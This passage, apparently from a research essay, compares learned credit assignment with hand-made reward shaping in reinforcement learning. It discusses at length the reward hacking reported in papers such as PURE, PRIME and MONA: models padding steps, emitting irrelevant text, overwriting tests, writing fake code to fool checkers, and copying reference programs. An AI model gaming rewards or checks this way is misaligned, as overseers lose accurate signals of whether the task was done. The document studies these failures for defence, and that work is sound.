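The method depends heavily on familiar names. In a simulated film recommendation task, it did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the films' names from the language model. In a video recommendation task where most items had only anonymous identifiers, it did worse than training on the ordinary step-by-step rewards. A language model can rule out the painting because it recognises paintings. But in a game where touching the painting unlocked the door, the same knowledge could lead it to credit the key instead.

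Language models can also be poor at finding causes in a record. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, the best accuracy at naming the step responsible for the failure was only about 14%. Newer models may do better, and finding one decisive mistake is harder than listing plausible contributors. But the low accuracy is a good reason to check a model's explanations rather than trust them because they sound sensible.

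### Which tests can detect misattributed credit

Researchers most often support a credit method with a plot that shows credit rising at events a person would consider important, as Raposo and colleagues did for the key. Such a plot can reveal credit in an absurd place, but it probably wouldn't reveal credit wrongly given to the painting. If the agent passed the painting one step before taking the key, a peak at one would look much like a peak at the other. Researchers also tend to show only a few episodes, and a peak in a plausible place can still be the wrong size.

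Better learning is also weak evidence that credit went to the steps that caused the reward. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* hides parts of a language model's reasoning, measures how much the probability of the answer falls, and gives more weight to the parts that lower it most when hidden. This improved results on school mathematics problems, and reversing the weights made them worse. The paper concludes that the weights capture genuine causal structure, but a crude rule that favoured calculations over filler phrases could pass the same test. Zhou and colleagues used a fairer control, moving the same credit to random steps, though this also tests whether the credit is useful rather than whether it is accurate.

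In small tasks, Meulemans and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works through all the possible states, to calculate each action's exact contribution and the exact policy gradient. They could then measure how far each method's updates were off on average and how much they varied. The calculation covers actions the agent never takes, so it would reveal that passing the painting without the key leads to a return of 0. It also separates errors in a learned model from faults in a method's definition of credit, such as the spurious contributions in state-based hindsight. But dynamic programming requires the full rules of the environment, so it can't check credit for a long proof or a web search.

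Interventions are the most practical test for larger tasks. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed language-model run with a corrected version, reruns all the later steps, and holds the step responsible if the outcome changes. This can expose credit given to events that only co-occur with the reward or share a hidden cause with it, and it works for actions the agent no longer varies. It can also find causes that are easy to misjudge when reading the record of a run. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay*, a customer's message tricks a support agent into giving a refund. The step that issues the refund appears to be the cause, but it only carries out a decision made in the step before.

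Luck can also distort these tests, because one changed outcome proves little when the rerun involves chance. The tester has to repeat the rerun many times or hold the random events fixed. Changing one step at a time also misses redundant causes, such as the two keys. A correction that rescues a failed run doesn't prove that the corrected step caused the failure, because a good later step can sometimes repair an earlier mistake.

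When the environment can't be restarted, a learned model could replace it. *Look Back* trains models to predict how a recorded episode would have changed if the agent had acted differently under the same random events. One version infers the random input that would have produced the observed result, then reuses that input with a different action. But if every training episode pairs the painting with the key, the model has no data on either one alone, so someone still has to try the painting without the key in the real environment.

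## Do agents learn to exploit the learned credit?

An error in a credit model does more harm once the agent can exploit it, because training pushes the agent towards steps that the model overrates. Suppose a learned bonus in Key-to-Door wrongly gives 0.5 points for stepping onto the mat in front of the door. An agent that steps on and off the mat 20 times collects 10 points, twice what it would get for opening the door. Raising reward this way without doing the task is called reward hacking. A conserving redistribution could make the same mistake, but its final correction would subtract the 10 points.

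The most direct evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a language model's answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model trained on these scores can earn a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies in which models padded their mathematical solutions with correct but pointless steps, or wrote very few steps, without getting more answers right.

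*On Designing Effective RL Reward* proposes two remedies. The Clip mechanism gives most steps a reward of 0 and poor steps a negative reward, so extra steps can't increase the total. The Delta mechanism rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, so the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score. Five steps that each score 0.9 therefore give a total reward of 0.9, instead of the 4.5 from summing their scores.

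### Sums and minima

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in more detail. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up the rewards from that step onwards, which Cheng and colleagues call sum-form credit. Their method, PURE, uses min-form credit, in which the value of an answer is the score of its worst step. The table compares the two on made-up scores.

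| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Same solution after two extra thinking steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Thinking, then a wrong solution | 0.9, 0.9, $-0.5$ | 1.3 | $-0.5$ |
| Five thinking steps and no solution | 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.9 |

"Thinking" here means discussing how to approach the problem. Such steps are easy to get right, so they score well. When the step scores are summed, each thinking step adds 0.9, and the highest-scoring answer in the table contains no attempt at the problem. When the minimum step score is used instead, extra thinking steps don't raise the total, but the answer with no solution still scores slightly higher because it contains no step that could score badly.

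One training example shows how summing step scores changes a model's behaviour. The model wrote three thinking steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then six solution steps, which scored 0.90, $-0.53$, 0.70, $-0.70$, $-0.22$ and $-0.32$. Adding the scores from each step onwards gives the thinking steps credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps get negative credit, including the two with good scores, because mistakes follow them. The update therefore makes thinking more likely and solving less likely, although the individual scores were reasonably accurate.

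Min-form credit is defined by the worst step, $w$. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ in an answer of $n$ steps, the return from that step is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, and later steps get no credit either way. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate this by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the algorithm alone:

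$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

The weights favour low scores, and they do so more strongly when the temperature $T$ is small. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the nine scores above give a total of about $-0.66$, close to the true minimum of $-0.70$.

### What happened in training

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as training on outcome rewards in about 30% as many steps.

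Cheng and colleagues also tried giving the model step scores on every problem and an outcome reward on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the five benchmarks. All runs with step scores used min-form credit.

| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
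| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The mixture did best with all three models, but the headline figure of 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, the mixture scored 82.5% and outcome rewards alone scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture's average lead is about 0.6 points. Each score also comes from the best version of the model saved during training, which favours lucky runs. The collapse with summed scores is much larger than these differences, so that finding is more reliable.

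Across their runs, Cheng and colleagues observed three exploits:

- The model thought about the problem without solving it. Summed scores caused this, as in the example above.
- The model put its whole answer into a single, very long step. This came from a version of the update that subtracted an average score at every step. If the average is 0.1, an answer with ten steps loses 1.0 and an answer with one step loses 0.1, even when their total scores are equal. Spreading the subtraction over tokens removed the incentive.
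- The model wrote something irrelevant, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right and judges each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it gave these answers high scores.

Only the last of these is mainly a failure of the scorer. The other two arose from how the training algorithm combined the scores, which is why changing the formula helped so much.

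Using the minimum step score didn't prevent the last exploit, which appeared in every run trained on step scores alone. In one run, the total score rose sharply at training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. This fits the made-up table, where an answer with no solution still had the highest minimum. An outcome reward removes the incentive, because a response such as "Happy Birthday" would be marked incorrect.

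But when Cheng and colleagues summed the scores, training also collapsed at step 25, even with an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. In another run, they used the minimum and the outcome rewards but doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that ended in the right result, so the checker marked them correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

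These failures occurred even though the scorer did well on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. It scored 57.5, above the previous best of 56.5 reported with the benchmark. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will hold up when a model trains against it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and argues that researchers should judge process reward models by their effect on the models they train.

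### Step scores learned from outcomes

PURE's scorer learned from human labels on single steps, whereas most learned credit methods work from the totals or outcomes of whole episodes. This difference matters for the first exploit because a thinking step can be correct without bringing the model closer to an answer. A scorer trained on correctness will rate such a step highly every time. A good predictor of the outcome would give it no credit, because the chance of success hasn't changed, so summing the credit over many such steps would do no harm.

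Implicit process rewards are a closer comparison, because they need only outcome labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, and the other, $\pi_\phi$, becomes the scorer. The score of an answer $y$ to a given question is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

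where $\beta$ is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Training raises this score for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. In one version, a score of 3 means that the scorer considers the answer about 95% likely to be correct.

Both models generate text one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens:

$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} .$$

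Each term is the reward for one token. If the scorer gives the next token a probability of 0.6 and the fixed copy gives it 0.2, the reward is $0.05 \times \log 3 \approx 0.055$. If the scorer gives it only 0.1, the reward is about $-0.035$.

Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total after any token is a kind of average, weighted toward high scores, of the final scores the answer could get if the fixed copy finished it. If the answer is equally likely to end with a score of 1 or 0, the running total is about 0.97 when $\beta = 0.05$, and it approaches the ordinary average of 0.5 when $\beta$ is very large. Each token's reward is therefore the change in a prediction, much as in RUDDER. However, RUDDER's final correction makes its rewards add up to the actual return, while these rewards add up to the scorer's own rating of the answer.

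The first experiments used the scorer to pick the best of up to 64 finished answers. This tests a scorer much less severely than training does, because the model writing the answers never adapts to the scores. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) then used the token rewards in training. Its method, PRIME, adds them to the outcome reward and updates the scorer after every batch of answers.

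### What updating the scorer changed

Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, but the potential doesn't return to zero at the end of the answer, so the token rewards can change which policy is best. An answer's total reward is its outcome plus its score. If a correct answer has an outcome of 1 and a score of 0.3, and a wrong one has an outcome of 0 and a score of 2, the wrong answer earns more reward. An agent could therefore exploit PRIME in principle, and whether it does depends on how good the scorer remains during training.

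If the model finds a type of wrong answer that the scorer overrates, it will produce more answers of that type. The checker marks them wrong, and the scorer's next update lowers their score. The model samples four answers to each of 256 problems at every step, so the scorer gets a steady supply of the model's latest answers. Updating a scorer this way would be far too expensive if it needed human step labels.

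To test the effect, Cui and colleagues trained a scorer in advance on 500,000 extra examples, then compared a frozen copy with one that kept learning. They measured how often each scorer ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. The frozen scorer started with high accuracy but gradually got worse during training. The updated scorer got better, and the model trained with it ended with higher accuracy on the benchmarks. A scorer that began as a copy of the starting model did best, although at first it gave every token a reward of zero.

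Cui and colleagues interpret the decline of the frozen scorer as reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence than the collapse in PURE. A scorer can also lose accuracy because the style of the model's answers has changed, even if the model hasn't learned to exploit it. A learned score that rises while the share of correct answers falls, as at step 270 in PURE, would be evidence of exploitation. Every PRIME run also included the outcome reward, which limited how much the model could gain from exploiting the scorer. Updating the scorer before using it on each batch made it more accurate but left the training rewards about the same.

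With updates to the scorer, the learned rewards seem to have helped more than they hurt. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone. PRIME was still ahead after 800 steps, so any exploitation of the scorer was too small to cancel the benefit.

The scorer can also serve as a baseline, which the model can't exploit. Used this way, it averaged 36.6% on the same benchmarks, compared with 37.8% when its output was added to the reward and 36.0% with neither. The safer method was therefore less beneficial, although the differences are small.

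VinePPO avoids a fallible learned scorer by estimating each step's value from repeated completions, but this takes more computation. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes such estimates as less susceptible to reward hacking than learned scores. A step can gain credit only if the model succeeds more often after it, as judged by the outcome checker. When Cui and colleagues ran both methods on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4% final accuracy, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

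### Games and robots

The evidence from games and robots is less direct. Raposo and colleagues trained the policy of their Atari Skiing agent only on synthetic returns. Its best runs still scored well in the real game, so in those runs the agent can't have been exploiting the learned signal at the game's expense. Ren and colleagues trained robots on a proxy reward, and the robots' true reward also improved.

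Final scores alone can't show whether exploitation caused the less successful runs. For instance, RUDDER's spurious rewards in Hero might have misled the agent without giving it anything to exploit, since the final correction kept the total reward unchanged. To check for exploitation, researchers would need to plot the learned reward against the real return throughout training, as Cheng and colleagues did for step scores.

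### Which features go with exploitation

The runs that went wrong differed from those that didn't in how the learned rewards add up, whether the scorer keeps learning, and whether the agent also receives an outcome reward.

| Training run | Total learned reward | Scorer | Outcome reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE, summed | Grows with extra steps | Frozen | None | Collapsed at step 25 |
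| PURE, summed | Grows with extra steps | Frozen | On 10% of problems | Collapsed at step 25 |
| PURE, minimum | Limited to one step's score | Frozen | None | Exploited at step 270 |
| PURE, minimum | Limited to one step's score | Frozen | On 10% of problems | Stable at the normal weight |
| PRIME, frozen scorer | Scorer's opinion of the answer | Frozen | On every problem | Scorer became less accurate |
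| PRIME | Scorer's opinion of the answer | Updated | On every problem | Scorer became more accurate |
| Synthetic returns in Skiing | Sum over states visited | Updated | None | Best runs reached human level |

How the rewards add up had the largest effect. None of these runs conserved the original total, but limiting the learned reward to one step's score delayed the problem from step 25 to step 270. Adding some outcome rewards to that one-step score then prevented the problem at the normal weight, but adding them to the summed scores did not. The two PRIME runs with the same pretrained scorer isolate the effect of updating it. Skiing shows that an agent can do well without a conserved total or an outcome reward, at least when the predictor keeps learning from real results.

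No experiment here varies all three features together, so their relative importance is uncertain. Conserving the total reward has the strongest theoretical support, because an agent that maximizes the sum of all its rewards then can't gain by exploiting the credit model.

That protection covers only errors in the credit, because a conserving redistribution passes on any flaw in the outcome reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried denser rewards for a coding model that could cheat by overwriting its own tests, but got no clear results.

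## Is learned credit a safer specification than a hand-made bonus?

A designer who writes a bonus specifies both the outcome the agent should reach and the steps that seem to lead to it. With learned credit, the designer specifies only the outcome, and the algorithm infers the steps from the agent's experience. This spares the designer from guessing the steps, but it also removes the only part of the specification that could counteract a faulty outcome reward.

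Guesses about which steps deserve reward often go wrong, as the looping cyclist showed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model trained on the sum of rewards for correct answers and for desirable behaviour learned to collect the behaviour rewards without getting more answers right. At training step 1,302, its total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. Changing the weights would not have removed the problem, because the model could still earn behaviour rewards for a wrong answer. The proposed fix is to give those rewards only when the answer is correct. That removes the incentive to abandon the task, but a correct answer padded with rewarded behaviour could still earn more than a plain one.

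Yang and colleagues were similarly surprised when they added a length penalty to T1, their terminal agent, and the number of turns per task grew past 50 and kept growing. They left the penalty out of the main run, where the value network alone assigned credit, and the number levelled off at about 21. The plain score isn't reliably safe either, since training a smaller model on it had also led to ever longer runs.

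### The loop test

Suppose picking up the key carries a learned bonus of 5. The agent picks it up ten times, dropping it in between, and then opens the door for the environment's reward of 5. The figures below are calculated from this hypothetical case.

| Reward scheme | From the ten pickups | From everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bonus, hand-made or learned | 50 | $+5$ | 55 |
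| Hand-made potential of 5 for holding the key | 50 | $-45$ | 5 |
| Conserving redistribution with a bad predictor | 50 | $-45$ | 5 |

The additive bonus makes the loop worth ten times as much as the door. With the potential, the agent loses 5 each time it drops the key and another 5 when the episode ends, while the redistribution removes the excess through its final correction. The loop test distinguishes additive schemes from conserving ones, and a hand-made bonus can pass it. A designer could also give the bonus only for the first pickup.

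The hand-made potential is safer when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a deduction of 50 that comes 100 steps after the pickups counts for only about 18, so a redistribution that preserves the undiscounted total would make the loop profitable again. Potential-based shaping includes the discount factor in the bonus, so its guarantee still holds.

An additive bonus that keeps learning has a safeguard that a hand-made bonus lacks. In the method of Raposo and colleagues, the contributions of earlier states have to predict the environment's reward. If every recent episode contains ten pickups and ends with a reward of 5, a contribution of 0.5 per pickup fits the data, but a contribution of 5 doesn't. Refitting could therefore shrink the bonus until the loop earns only 5 extra. But it could fit the data equally well by shrinking the network's gate and leaving the bonus unchanged.

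### When the outcome reward is wrong

Passing the loop test means that the agent can't earn more than the outcome reward allows, but it doesn't protect against errors in the outcome reward itself. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found many such errors. In one study, a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. In another, an automated attacker found known-wrong patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of the software tasks sampled.

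In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

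A good redistribution would give the "python" exploit precise credit. Suppose the model solves 40% of the problems without the exploit and rarely writes code. A predictor trained on the faulty checker's rewards would output about 0.4 until the word "python" appears, and 1 afterwards. The step that begins the imitation code would earn about $+0.6$, and the made-up result would earn 0. With a correct checker, the same step would earn about $-0.4$. Redistribution would therefore reinforce the exploit because the predictor correctly identifies what caused the faulty checker's reward.

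Redistribution would probably also reinforce fooling a checker faster. If the agent counts later rewards, redistribution leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its noise. This can help the agent learn to fool a checker in fewer episodes, just as it can help it learn to fetch a key. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

Subtler flaws raise the same concern. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that reach the right answer through a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones. An outcome reward gives these solutions full credit. A method that credits increases in the chance of success would favour the unexplained step, because that step makes the right answer likely. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages models to guess and check, since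 the reward is the same whether an answer is derived or found by searching. It suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome, which requires information that redistribution doesn't add.

A model doesn't always learn to exploit flaws in its reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak programming tests with training on stricter ones. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and about 48% of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded were actually incorrect. But the weak tests rewarded errors the model already made, and the study found no sign that it had learned to make more of them. More precise credit might or might not change that.

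### Why conserving the total can't repair it

In the run with "Certainly", almost every answer eventually earned the full reward, right or wrong, so the model could gain little reward by improving its arithmetic. An additive bonus for each correct partial sum would still have given good answers more reward than bad ones. Making step rewards potential-based keeps bad ones from changing the goal, but it would also keep this bonus from correcting it. The bonus would cancel by the end of the episode, so a wrong answer with the right opening word would still earn as much as a correct one.

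Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that even occasional independent information can help. When they used the correct checker at one training step in ten, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. For the "python" error, that schedule only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the correct checker at every second step to prevent it.

The number of honest successes also affects how much credit a cheating attempt gets. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, found that small models often copied the reference program instead of writing their own. When no honest attempt works, the copied program may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. GRPO's formula gives a single success in a group of eight an advantage of about $+2.6$. If four honest attempts also succeed, the copied program's advantage falls to about $+0.8$.

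Partial rewards reduce this imbalance. When Wong and colleagues rewarded a coding model for the share of tests it passed, the first 50 cheating attempts had a lower average advantage than with pass-or-fail rewards. Cheating took hold slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The partial rewards gave more credit to incomplete attempts. Moving a reward to earlier steps leaves every attempt's total unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the imbalance in this way.

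### The argument against step rewards built from outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that step rewards shouldn't depend on outcomes when an agent might find exploits that its overseers can't recognise. Their method trains the agent only on the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. Later rewards don't count towards earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing by setting up an exploit for a later step. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step exploits and their method didn't, even with the same rewards.

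The protection failed when a measured outcome replaced the overseer's judgement. A frozen model finished the task after each step, and the result became that step's reward. The agent then learned to exploit the frozen model. VinePPO estimates each step's value in much the same way, by completing the answer and checking it.

An optimal redistribution should have the same weakness, because it moves all the expected later reward to the step that makes that reward possible. Even an agent that considered only its immediate reward would then learn to set up the exploit. A hand-written bonus doesn't depend on what happened next, so it can serve as the overseer's judgement.

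This is the strongest argument for hand-made rewards, but the agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, and it can still exploit a mistake in the reward for a single step. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### Reading the rewards

A learned reward is harder to check than a hand-written rule, such as 5 points for picking up a key, and it can follow a strange rule while appearing to work. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal square. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, and the network learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they added many goals to the picture, the network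 output a negative number. In the Atari game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the score display.

An agent trained on the grid network's rewards did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, so testing the agent wouldn't have revealed the problem. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object. Nothing in the training data distinguished "reached the goal" from "no goal in sight". These networks were trained with the true reward for every step, whereas return decomposition usually has only one total per episode, so even more rules can fit its data.

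Michaud and colleagues also argue for inspecting rewards rather than policies, since a goal is often simpler than the means of achieving it. That advantage is weaker for redistributed rewards, because in RUDDER's ideal scheme each reward is a difference between Q-values, which depend on what the policy is likely to do later.

The rewards also change during training, because the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues keeps adjusting the redistribution to the current policy. Someone who inspects the rewards early in training may therefore learn little about the later ones. Freezing the model would keep an early inspection valid, but the frozen scorer in the PRIME experiments became less accurate as the policy changed.

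Hand-made shaping can be hard to read too. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, plotted the reward for every move in a grid with a single rewarded square. After they added a bonus based on distance, the goal became much harder to make out. They then searched for a potential that would simplify the reward, and recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preferences still had a lot of noise after the same search, which they take as a sign of real errors. A designer who publishes the potential separately from the outcome reward keeps the hand-made goal easy to see.

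Learned credit can also use measures and subgoals that people can understand. *Latent Reward* (2024) redistributes the return through several such measures of performance. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains a value network on subgoals that a designer chose. In the standard version, the policy learns from a weighted sum of the subgoals' estimated values. In another version, the subgoals only help train the value network, and the policy learns from the estimated value of the final goal alone. This second version did much better than training without subgoals on long robot tasks in a simulated kitchen.

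A separate test used value networks to choose among actions proposed by a fixed policy. On one kitchen task, success rose from 23% to 55% with a network trained on subgoals, and stayed at 23% with a network trained without them. The version that uses only the final goal's value shows that a designer's knowledge can speed up learning without rewarding the agent for subgoals, although errors in the value network can still lead the policy to poor actions.

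### Credit as a way to find flaws

Precise credits can reinforce a flaw in the reward, but they can also help a designer find it. In the "python" example, a designer who looked at the credits would see a jump of 0.6 at the start of some imitation code and know that something was wrong with the checker. Spreading the reward evenly would give every token the same credit, so the credits would not reveal the flaw. The designer could also train a return predictor only for inspection and never use its output as a reward, so the agent would have no incentive to exploit the predictor.

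The jump disappears as the exploit spreads. If the model writes "python" in half its answers, the predicted reward starts at 0.7 and the jump is 0.3. At 90%, the prediction starts at 0.94 and the jump is 0.06. In one of Egashira and colleagues' runs, with a checker that accepted answers close to the right one, nearly all wrong answers earned the reward by about training step 50. A designer who waited until training ended to check the credit might find almost none at any step of an answer.

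Two related methods search reward models for the internal features behind an exploit. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) compares mathematically wrong steps that received high scores with all other steps, and finds the features that differ most. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward a model seems to have learned, splits it into features, and flags those that contribute unusually strongly to the reward in known cases of exploitation. Both methods need labelled examples of the problem. A list of the largest jumps in credit needs no such labels, but a person still has to judge which jumps look wrong.

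### Experiments that would separate the two

Egashira and colleagues have released their code, which would be a good starting point for a direct comparison. Researchers could train the same model in four ways, with an additive hand-made bonus, the same bonus in potential-based form, an additive learned bonus and a conserving redistribution. They could test each with two faults, one in the step rewards and one in the checker. The arguments above predict the following results.

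| Scheme | Correct checker, bad step rewards | Faulty checker, accurate step model or well-chosen bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Additive hand-made bonus | Agent may pursue the bonus | Bonus may keep teaching correct arithmetic |
| Potential-based hand-made bonus | Goal stays the same, learning slows | Agent learns the flaw |
| Additive learned bonus | Agent may pursue the bonus until refitting corrects it | Agent learns the flaw, perhaps sooner |
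| Conserving redistribution | Goal stays the same, learning slows | Agent learns the flaw, perhaps sooner |

The comparison should also include the controls that Zhou and colleagues used, even credit and randomly placed credit.

The *reward-correctness gap* from *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) is a useful measure. It is the average reward from the faulty checker minus the average accuracy according to a stricter one. Researchers should record how many updates each scheme needs to reach a given gap, and how many it needs to reach a given accuracy with a correct checker. If learned credit halves both numbers, the model learns to exploit the flaw and to do the task twice as fast, and people have less time to notice the flaw. If learned credit speeds up the exploit more than the task, it is the more dangerous scheme even after allowing for faster learning. That could easily happen, because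 an opening word is a single step that appears in many answers, while correct arithmetic depends on many different steps.

Rare flaws in the checker should be tested in separate training runs. Egashira and colleagues found that uncommon phrases associated with wrong answers usually became rarer during training, even though the checker rewarded them. A learned credit method that picked out such a phrase from a few rewarded answers might reinforce it before it disappeared.

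A second experiment could test how easily reviewers find flaws planted in the step rewards and the checker. One group would see the code for a hand-made bonus, another its potential function, and a third the learned credits from several points in training. Reviewers should find bad step rewards more easily from written rules, and a faulty checker more easily from learned credits, at least early in training.
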